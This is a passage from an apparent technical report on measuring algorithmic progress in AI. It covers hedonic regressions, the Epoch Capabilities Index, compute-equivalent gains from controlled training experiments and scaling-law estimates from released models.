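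The regression does give an upper bound on the change in a buyer's cost of living. If a buyer receives extra income of h2(x1) − h1(x1), she can buy the same product as before and have as much left over for everything else. She may be better off still if she prefers one of the new products, so the payment is at least as large as she needs to maintain her standard of living. If the hedonic index falls by 20%, her true cost of living has therefore fallen by at least 20%. The argument needs further conditions when the old product is no longer on sale, and it assumes that the measured characteristics cover everything the buyer cares about. *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* cites an argument by Benkard and Bajari that unmeasured characteristics can bias a standard hedonic index upward.

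### Test scores in place of characteristics

All of this requires a measure of quality, but AI models seem to lack a stable set of characteristics on which to base one. In 2020, a language model's parameter count was a fair guide to its ability. But gpt-oss-20b has far fewer parameters than GPT-3 and is much more capable, so a regression on those two models would associate more parameters with lower capability.

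The economist William Nordhaus made a similar objection to hedonic regressions for computers, as Coyle and Hampton (2023) recount in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. These regressions use a fixed list of inputs, such as memory and clock speed, but the features that determine performance change over time. Nordhaus instead measured performance directly, in standardised operations per second, and calculated the cost per unit of performance.

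Coyle and Hampton extended his work with the SPEC benchmarks, which run real applications on a chip. SPEC has replaced its tests several times, so they linked the versions using machines with scores on more than one. Converted from base-10 logarithms, their results show the cost of computation falling by about 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, averaged over four types of test, against about 6% for the official chip price index. The results varied widely between tests, so someone still has to decide which kind of performance matters. For calculations with whole numbers, the cost fell by 44% a year when performance meant how many tasks a machine completed in a given time, but by only 22% when it meant how fast the machine finished one task.

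The same reply works for AI, because buyers want a model that can do their tasks, and a benchmark measures this more directly than a parameter count does. Bajari and colleagues instead avoided having to choose the characteristics themselves. They used neural networks to turn each product's description and photographs into a long list of numbers, which accounted for 80 to 90% of the variation in prices among products held back from the fitting. This approach seems less promising for AI models, since a developer's description of its own model is weak evidence of what the model can do.

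### Building a capability scale

A single benchmark doesn't last long enough to support an index. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, strong ones all score near 100% on an easy one, and few models have taken both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many benchmarks with a version of item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Their equation is

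expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, which testers call discrimination. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

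| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty much better, but WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 88% on the old and 12% on the new. By the equation, its capability is 20 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 20 below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 40 points harder. A model that scores 50% on the old benchmark and another that scores 50% on the new one are then 40 points apart, even if they have no benchmark in common. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities,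 difficulties and slopes at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

The links are weakest at the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and low scores fall on the flat part of the curve, where a large difference in capability hardly changes the score. Ho and colleagues suspect their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. Many of their scores also come from outside sources that don't all use the same scaffold, the software around a model that manages its prompts and tools.

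A single number also hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the equation predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A hedonic regression can include a second measure of quality, as Chow's did, but it needs enough models to estimate that measure's effect.

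The ECI is the regularly updated version of this scale, and it includes 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The 2025 paper used the single set of values that best fitted the scores. By 2026 Epoch AI had moved to a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values and uses the scores to estimate how probable each one is. For each model, it reports the probability-weighted average capability and an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. Each benchmark has its own level of noise, which shrinks as the expected score approaches 0 or 100%. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjustment to a common range. The method doesn't use release dates or training compute. If it did, the trend that a compute index is meant to measure might already be built into the scale.

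The revised method fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no interval. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI warns that new data can also change the scores of old models, so anyone who builds an index on the ECI should keep a copy of the version used.

### The regression with FLOP in place of price

Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute F by the equation

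C = k ln F + b

where k is the capability gained when ln F rises by one, which means about 2.7 times the compute. The term b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, and it rises over time. Solving for compute gives

ln F = C/k − b/k

This equation has the form of a time-dummy regression. Log FLOP replaces log price, capability is the quality measure, 1/k replaces β, and −b/k replaces the month effect. If b rises by Δb in a year, the log of the compute needed for any given capability falls by Δb/k, so the yearly compute-equivalent gain is exp(Δb/k). Using the LLaMA models, an early family of open models from Meta, Ho and colleagues get a k of 0.18 and a Δb of 0.30. These values give a gain of exp(0.30/0.18), or about 5.3, and they report 5. They don't describe their equation as a hedonic regression, so the parallel is this report's interpretation.

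The usual hedonic method, a time-dummy regression, estimates the slope β and the month effects together from all products. Training compute and algorithms have improved side by side, so their effects would be hard to separate this way. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate their slope, k, within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. They then use this k to calculate b for other models, and measure how fast b rises among the most capable models of their time.

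The estimated yearly gain is very sensitive to k. Since Δb is the part of the rise in capability that compute doesn't explain, the gain equals exp(ΔC/k) divided by the growth factor of compute. Suppose capability at the frontier rises by 0.6 in a year while training compute grows fivefold. The gain is then 5.6 if k is 0.18 and about 30 if k is 0.12. A lower k attributes more of the improvement to algorithms, and it also raises the amount of compute that would have been needed to achieve each unit of improvement.

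If k is constant, the scaling curves are parallel. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that k may itself have changed, but they don't have enough data to test this. With enough data, the remedy would be hedonic imputation, which fits a separate curve for each year. Suppose the first year's curve is C = 1.5 + 0.18 ln F and the second's is C = 1.8 + 0.20 ln F, with F in units of 10^23 FLOP. The gain is then a factor of 5.3 at a capability of 1.8 and 7.4 at a capability of 2.4. The index should include both, for the same reasons as in any comparison at two levels.

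The economic interpretation changes more than the algebra does. No market sets the number of FLOPs in a training run, so Rosen's balance of buyers' tastes and sellers' costs doesn't apply. If all the models share a recipe, k describes how that recipe responds to compute, and an experimenter can check it by training more models, which isn't possible for β. But Pakes's bound no longer applies, because it depends on a buyer who is free to choose something else.

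### The arbitrary zero

A simpler index that divides training FLOP, or price, by the capability score doesn't work, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI chose GPT-5's score of 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 for convenience. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 2.65. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but subtracting 100 from every score, which changes nothing about the models, would make it 67% higher. If both models had used the same training compute, GPT-5's FLOP per point would be 13% lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's before the subtraction and 40% lower after it.

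Differences between scores don't depend on where the scale's zero is set. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The ratio of 14 to 6 would also stay the same if the scale's unit changed.

For the same reason, rescaling or shifting the capability scores doesn't change the regression's estimate of the yearly gain. Multiplying every score by m and then adding c changes k to mk and b to mb + c, but c drops out of Δb and m cancels in Δb/k. For example, multiplying the scores by 25 raises k to 4.5 and Δb to 7.5, and the gain is still 5.3.

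Uneven stretching of the scale is a more serious problem. The distances between models on the ECI depend on the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope. With a different curve, the models might stay in almost the same order but be spaced differently. *The Price of Intelligence* found that removing six suspect benchmarks from its own capability scale left the ranking nearly unchanged but substantially slowed the estimated fall in prices.

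A compute index has some protection against this. If an old and a new recipe have both reached the same capability, the ratio of the compute they needed doesn't depend on the score assigned to that capability. The spacing of the capability scale matters only when the index maker has to interpolate between observed models or extrapolate beyond them. This is another reason to prefer capability levels that both recipes have reached.

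### Errors in compute and capability

One can fit the same line by regressing capability on log compute, as Ho and colleagues do, or log compute on capability, as in a hedonic price regression. The two regressions would agree if the data were perfect and every model in a given year used the same recipe. Errors make them differ, because random error in the right-hand variable flattens the estimated slope. The error spreads out the values of that variable without any matching change in the other, so the other appears to respond less than it does.

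The flattening biases the two regressions in opposite directions. If some training budgets are wrong, regressing capability on compute underestimates k and overestimates the rate of progress. If capability is noisy, regressing compute on capability underestimates 1/k, so it overestimates k and underestimates the rate of progress. In the earlier case, capability rises by 0.6 a year, compute grows fivefold and the true k is 0.18. Both biases would appear there if random error made up a tenth of the variance in each variable among models of the same year.

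| Method | Estimated k | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| Capability regressed on compute | 0.162 | 8.1 |
| Compute regressed on capability | 0.20 | 4.0 |

Even these modest errors produce a twofold disagreement from the same data and equation. Real errors could easily be as large. Outsiders often know a training budget only to within a factor of two. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, runs from 133 to 138, a width equal to about four months of progress at the recent pace. In *The Price of Intelligence*, which has capability on the right-hand side, changing how the error in capability is treated moves the annual log rate from 0.51 to 0.89.

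If only one variable contains errors, it should go on the left side of the regression, where random error makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it. Meta published the size and training data of its LLaMA models, so their compute is fairly well known, and it is sensible to put capability on the left when estimating k within those families. If both variables contain errors that are unrelated to each other and to the true values, the true k lies between the two estimates. An index maker who doesn't know how large the errors are can then publish both gains as limits.

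Differences between recipes can make those limits wrong. Developers working in the same year differ in skill, and the more skilled ones may also have larger budgets. Both regressions will then tend to attribute some of the gains from better recipes to compute, so both may overestimate k and underestimate progress. Comparing models within one family avoids this but leaves very few data points, since each family that Ho and colleagues used has four models.

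## What controlled training experiments show

The regressions in the previous section rely on whatever models developers chose to release. A researcher who trains the models herself can have as many as she can pay for, including ones that no company would build, such as a new model with outdated methods. She can train models with old and new methods on the same data, using several amounts of compute for each, and evaluate them on the same test. Within the range of the experiment, she can then measure the compute-equivalent gain directly instead of guessing how the old methods would have performed.

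The available compute limits that range. To match the new method's performance, the old method needs more compute by exactly the factor that the researcher wants to measure, so larger gains take more compute to observe.

### AlexNet's accuracy for less compute

The 44-fold gain since AlexNet comes from an early experiment of this kind. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained a series of image-recognition networks, mostly from public code. The threshold was 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A network reached it when the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs. Between 2012 and 2019, the training compute needed to reach this threshold halved about every 16 months.

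Minor choices change this figure a good deal. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes through the data, but it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for reducing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) in the newer networks, but not in AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 and made no meaningful difference to final accuracy. However, only AlexNet's developers had tuned their network for this particular level of accuracy, which lowers the measured gain.

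The choice of threshold mattered less than Hernandez and Brown had feared. At a threshold of 92.9%, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, efficiency doubled every 17 months. The choice of task mattered more. In English-to-French translation, a 2017 system needed 61 times less compute than one from three years earlier, so efficiency doubled every six months. The 44-fold gain was measured on one test at one threshold, and Hernandez and Brown leave open how far it generalises.

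### Putting old parts back

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues released in November 2025 and revised a year later, reports the most thorough experiment of this kind on language models. They wanted to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others, based on released models, that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

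The first experiments were ablations, each of which put one older component back into a modern model and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better, and 5.3 was the lowest value that every altered version could reach. The model was a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models.

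| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer | Rescaling it after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Other schedules | under 1.05 |

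Together, the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested account for a factor of less than 10 at this scale. They estimate from other papers that the innovations they didn't test add less than another factor of 10. That leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

### Curves with different slopes

Accounting for scale closes most of this gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on the same web text at about a dozen sizes. The oldest was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The others were a transformer with 2017 components and a modern transformer. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. Epoch AI puts the compute range at 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, with all the LSTMs below 10^17.

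For each family they fitted the curve

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

where C is training compute and 1.9 is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable.

| Family | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| 2017 transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The gain depends on scale if the old and new methods have different exponents α. Setting their losses equal and solving for the old method's compute gives a gain proportional to C^(α_new/α_old − 1), where C is the new method's compute. Between the two transformers, this power is 0.045, so ten times more compute raises the gain by about 11%. Between the LSTM and the modern transformer, it is 0.39, so the same increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

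In the first version of the paper, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. In the revised version, the gains are 7.9 and 29. In both versions, the gain roughly quadruples as compute increases thirtyfold, so the two architectures' scaling curves are clearly not parallel.

### From 10^16 to 10^23 FLOP

The large numbers associated with this paper come from extrapolation. A power law through the first version's two points has an exponent of ln(26/6.3)/ln 30, or about 0.42. At 10^23 FLOP, 10^8 times the compute of the first point, it gives a gain of 6.3 × 10^(8 × 0.42), or roughly 14,000. The paper's total at about that scale was 21,400, which includes a factor of 2 for mixture of experts taken from other papers. The rough agreement doesn't confirm either figure, because both are extrapolated from the same measurements.

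The upper point, 3 × 10^16 FLOP, is about 3 million times smaller than 10^23 FLOP. Even the gain of 26 at that point seems to rest partly on extrapolation, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match the transformer, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17.

The revised points give an exponent of 0.38 and a gain of about 9,000 at 10^23 FLOP. That gain is a third lower than before, although both measured gains rose. The paper's total for 2012 to 2023 fell from 6,930 to 3,360, with the new figure calculated at a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also varied the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction. With the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, and this range covers only one source of error.

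Tuning also affects the comparison, because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time learning to scale LSTMs. Early LSTMs used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it memorising its data. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM trained on abundant web text did better without dropout, with a loss of 5.9 instead of 6.5. On their fitted LSTM curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute, which matches the whole measured gain at 10^15 FLOP. They made this correction, but acknowledge that some undiscovered setting could narrow the gap further or change how it varies with compute.

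The revised paper attributes 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms, to two scale-dependent changes: the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and training text. Together they contribute a factor of about 1,270, while everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that developers put most additional compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling.

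Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this second change from published scaling laws, without training any models to test it. Their formula gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, almost nothing at 10^19, and about 7 at 10^23. Because the gain falls and then rises, no single power law describes it. The calculation assumes that developers would otherwise have kept following the 2020 advice exactly at every scale.

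The factor of 2 for mixture of experts may be too low. Forethought cites one paper that estimates a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP and another that estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22. In both papers, the gain increases with scale. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, if nothing else changed.

### Why separate gains don't multiply

If one innovation halves the compute needed and another cuts it to a third, the two together may not cut it to a sixth. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by reverting four components of the modern transformer at once. The separate gains multiply to a factor of 3.55, but the combined gain was only 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9.

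One reason is that engineers tune the parts of a model to work together. Putting one old part back into a modern model can hurt performance more than that part did in the old model, where everything else suited it. Two innovations may also solve the same problem, such as unstable training, so adding the second helps less once the first is in place.

The size of the shortfall is unclear. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted curves. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, they got 2.7 and 5.9, so the combined gain from the four transformer components is much closer to 3.55, the product of their separate gains. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago added three innovations to a small copy of GPT-2, separately and together, and found that the gains nearly multiplied. At about 50 million parameters, the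 product of the separate gains was 3.65 and the combined gain was 3.48. At about 110 million, the product was 1.92 and the combined gain was 1.80.

An index that multiplies the gains from individual innovations would inherit these errors. Suppose innovation A alone gives a 2x gain, B alone gives 3x, and both together give 4x. Multiplying the separate gains gives 6x. A's gain is 2x if developers adopt it first but only 4/3x if they already use B, so an innovation's gain depends on which others are already in use. Chaining the estimates would also compound the errors from year to year. It is safer to train models with each year's complete recipe and compare the results, using ablations only to explain where the gain came from.

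### Larger runs and fairer tuning

In the same study by Sanderson and colleagues, the gain from the three-innovation package fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size. Two other methods, which simplify how the model relates tokens to one another, were harmful in the smaller model, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, and nearly neutral in the larger one. These results are suggestive at best, because the runs stopped after 50,000 of the about 600,000 steps that full training takes, and the results table is inconsistent. One of the two methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which implies a gain above 1 by the paper's definition, but the table gives 0.964.

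Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned much more carefully in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Their largest runs used about 10^21 FLOP, at least a thousand times more than any run by Gundlach and colleagues. Developers of new optimizers had often reported twofold speedups. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied version of GPT-3's recipe could speed up training by as much, so many of the reported speedups may reflect a badly tuned baseline. Compared with well-tuned AdamW, the best optimizers sped up training by a factor of about 1.4 in the smallest models and only 1.1 in the largest.

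That decline may be due to tuning. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of Muon, one of the optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested. In both, Muon keeps an advantage of about 40% as models grow, provided that researchers adjust its settings correctly for each size. An experimenter who sees a gain shrink or grow therefore can't be sure whether the method or the tuning is responsible.

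Chen and colleagues' own experiment is the strongest evidence so far of scale dependence in larger models, partly because they tuned a separate recipe for every design. Their best design adds layers to the model partway through training, which saves computation in the early stages. Its gain over a standard transformer was 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP. They then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times as much as the largest run used to fit their curve. The gain was 1.8, which matched the curve's prediction. Gundlach and colleagues have no comparable check on their extrapolation.

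The gain in this case grows by only 10 to 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, much more slowly than the gain from LSTMs to transformers. Chen and colleagues project that it will reach 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP. The same model also matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks, using about a twentieth of its compute. Dividing 20 by 1.8 leaves a factor of about 11 for everything else that has changed since 2020, including the data.

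### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments miss any gain from better data. A September 2026 essay, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, describes an experiment that varied both the model recipe and the training text. The researchers combined seven published recipes with seven public text collections, released between 2019 and 2025, and trained the resulting models with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because loss on one text collection would favor models trained on similar text.

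At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold compute gain over the oldest, and the newest model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The essay describes the two effects as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add in scores don't necessarily multiply in compute. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives about 44, whereas changing both at once gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. An index that multiplied separate series for data and algorithms would have overstated progress threefold.

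The data gain also depends heavily on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on an older set of web pages, probably because knowledge of patents or code doesn't help answer questions in everyday English. The models trained on the Pile might have done better on a coding benchmark.

Gains from filtering may shrink with scale. The essay suggests that a small model can learn only a limited amount, so its data must be chosen carefully, while a large one has room for almost everything. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which concludes that with enough compute, the best policy is not to filter at all. If so, gains from better data shrink with scale while gains from better architectures grow, and a total gain measured at 10^19 FLOP could be too high or too low for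 the frontier.

### Reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. There is little controlled evidence on its efficiency. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes small-scale experiments that varied model size, the amount of initial training on text, and the compute used for reinforcement learning. When the total compute budget was small, training on more text was the better use of it. As the budget grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning rose.

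Small-scale tests will therefore tend to undervalue reinforcement learning, and tests that give it a fixed share of the budget will compare methods at a split that suits only one scale. Forethought also says that a model has to succeed some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, so reinforcement learning may barely work below a certain model size. Forethought knows of no study that measures how its compute-equivalent gain changes with compute. An index based on current experiments would have to leave out that relationship or estimate it from released models.

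### Training speed records

Public contests are an imperfect substitute for controlled experiments. Many competitors work on tuning to reach a fixed target with fewer resources, but their savings can come from sources other than better algorithms. In DAWNBench, which began in 2017, entrants had to train an image-recognition model to ResNet-50's accuracy. According to Hernandez and Brown, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 within a year, a factor of 184. They found that the FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold over about four years. Most of the saving in the contest must have come from cheaper or faster chips, lower cloud prices, and fuller use of each chip, none of which belongs in an index of algorithmic progress.

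A contest can also reward learning from scarce text at the expense of compute efficiency. The slowrun benchmark, which *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes, gives every entrant the same 100 million tokens and almost unlimited compute, so a winning entry might use a hundred times more compute than the last one. The best methods also differ when text is scarce. When Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens, running the same layers repeatedly reached the standard design's best loss with 2.2 times less compute, because it made the model deeper without adding parameters it could use to memorise the text. Speed records can supply an index with well-tuned recipes, but someone still has to retrain models with them on the same hardware and data and count the FLOP.

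### What the experiments settle about the base period

These experiments show that scaling curves can have different slopes, so the choice of base period is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. Figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper illustrate how much it could matter. Between 2017 and 2025, the total gain over the LSTM rises to a factor of 21,400 if compute grows as it did at the frontier, but only to a factor of 155 if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Both rates rely on extrapolated curves, the first far more than the second.

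The size of the problem at frontier scale is still unknown. The largest controlled runs described here used about 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. The largest difference in slope comes from the smallest models, and the larger experiments found smaller differences, some in the opposite direction. That could mean scale dependence weakens as models grow, or only that nobody has compared designs as different as the LSTM and the transformer at larger scales.

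Directly testing the transformer's gain over the LSTM at large scale would be extraordinarily expensive. If the gain is about 9,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP, confirming it would take an LSTM run of almost 10^27 FLOP. Comparing one training recipe with the next would cost far less. To check Chen and colleagues' projected 2.7-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need one run of that size with the new design and one 2.7 times larger with the standard design. A large AI company could afford such a test, and a series of them would provide links for a chained index, measured at the scale where developers work.

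## What studies of released models estimate

Released models extend to the frontier, far beyond the largest controlled experiments. Hundreds have test scores and at least a rough estimate of training compute. But developers built them to be useful or to sell, so two models rarely differ only in their methods.

Researchers have estimated algorithmic progress from released models in two ways. Some fit a scaling law to many models at once and add a term for the release date. The date term measures how much better newer models perform with the same inputs, and the scaling law converts that improvement into compute. This method uses all the data but requires an assumption about the shape of the scaling curve. Others pick a score, find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and measure how fast this minimum falls. This avoids the assumption but discards every model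 that didn't set a record, which usually leaves fewer than ten.

### Scaling laws with a time trend

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, fitted a law of this kind to more than a hundred image-recognition models from the previous decade. They estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown had estimated 16 months by retraining networks. Erdil and Besiroglu attributed roughly 45% of the improvement in image recognition to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

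Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the design to text. They collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. About 231 models, released between 2012 and 2023, had all the data they needed. The measure of performance was loss on three long-established collections of text, two of them drawn from Wikipedia. Their equation is

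L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

with N_eff = N × exp(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × exp(g_D × t)

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years since a reference date. E is the floor that no model can get below, and A, B, α and β are constants. N_eff and D_eff are the effective parameters and effective data, the amounts that a developer using the reference year's methods would need for the same result. They grow at the rates g_N and g_D even if N and D stay the same. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, better methods make effective compute grow at the rate g_N + g_D.

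The rates depend on comparing two slopes, one for training data and one for time. With β at 0.04, roughly the fitted value, doubling the training data lowers the data term of the equation by 2.7%. If the term also falls by 2.7% a year when data stays fixed, a year of progress has the same effect as doubling the data.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3. Pooling the ten best versions hardly changes the central estimate but widens the interval for the halving time to 1.5 to 17.6 months.

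The 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain comes from extrapolating such a rate over 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in the data, and they note that data before 2017 are sparse.

Their estimate of the transformer's contribution depends on the form of the equation. They estimate a gain of 7.2 times over older designs, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, or about a fifth of all progress over nine years. The controlled experiments found a much larger gain because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The preferred equation gives every design the same exponents, so it can't directly represent an advantage that grows with scale. Since compute budgets rose over the period, the time trend probably includes part of that advantage.

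### Laboratories choose their own compute

The equation also assumes that everyone in the same year is equally good at training models. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories differ in skill and choose their budgets knowing how good their own methods are.

If the more skilled laboratories use more data, the regression attributes some of their skill to the data and overestimates β. A year's improvement then converts into too little data, so the estimated rate is too low. If they use less data, the estimate is too high. Whitfill considers both plausible. Companies with large datasets tend to have strong engineers, but a company that can already beat its rivals with a modest dataset has little reason to collect a larger one.

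Whitfill simulated the bias using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and an assumed true rate of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Both figures depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much skill varies between laboratories.

The note's only evidence on the direction of the bias is the value of β. Experiments that held the methods fixed gave a value of about 0.37, so the 0.04 from released models could mean the study overstates progress by a factor of nine. Dividing the whole log rate (the annual change in the natural logarithm) by nine would reduce the gain from 2.7 to 1.1 times a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, accepts the objection, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

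The low value of β may have a less damaging cause, however. Ho and colleagues generally set the floor E to zero because their data gave a poor estimate of it. Suppose the true loss is 2.0, and only 0.2 of it responds to data, with an exponent of 0.37. An equation without a floor would fit an exponent of about 0.037 to the whole loss. The measured yearly improvement would shrink in the same proportion, so the ratio of improvement to exponent, which determines the rate of progress, would stay the same. This would explain why adding a floor made little difference to the estimated halving time.

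A factor of nine also looks too large beside *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the experiment that combined seven model recipes with seven text collections. Newer data alone gave a gain of about 1.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025, at only 10^19 FLOP, and laboratories' choices of budget did not affect this estimate. The comparison is loose because the experiment covers later years than most of the 2024 data. Whitfill's general objection still applies to nearly every study of released models, and the direction of the bias remains unknown.

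### Capability scores and time horizons

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether a model can write software. The 2025 paper *Rosetta Stone* instead used its own capability scale, for models released since 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated k, the capability gained per unit of log compute, by averaging over three families of Meta's models, and got a gain of about 6 times a year. Other ways of estimating k gave very different results.

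| Source of the slope | k | Annual gain among the most capable models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7–50) |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6 |
| All models, ignoring release dates | 0.22 | 2.7 (1.1–6.5) |

Another version uses an ordinary regression of capability on both log compute and release date. It gives 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40, and its coefficients imply a k of about 0.12. Ignoring release dates makes compute look more useful than it is, since larger models also tend to have newer methods. Including release dates should correct this, but compute and methods have improved too closely together for the regression to separate their effects reliably. Ho and colleagues don't know why the LLaMA 3.1 models give such a low k, and they trust that family's estimate least.

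The estimate also depends on the period. In the same data, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. If that rate held throughout and k was 0.168, the implied algorithmic gain was 1.6 times a year before the break and 12 times a year after it. The date of the break is uncertain, and the method that found it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated series that had none. But reasoning models arrived during the later period, so an acceleration would be unsurprising.

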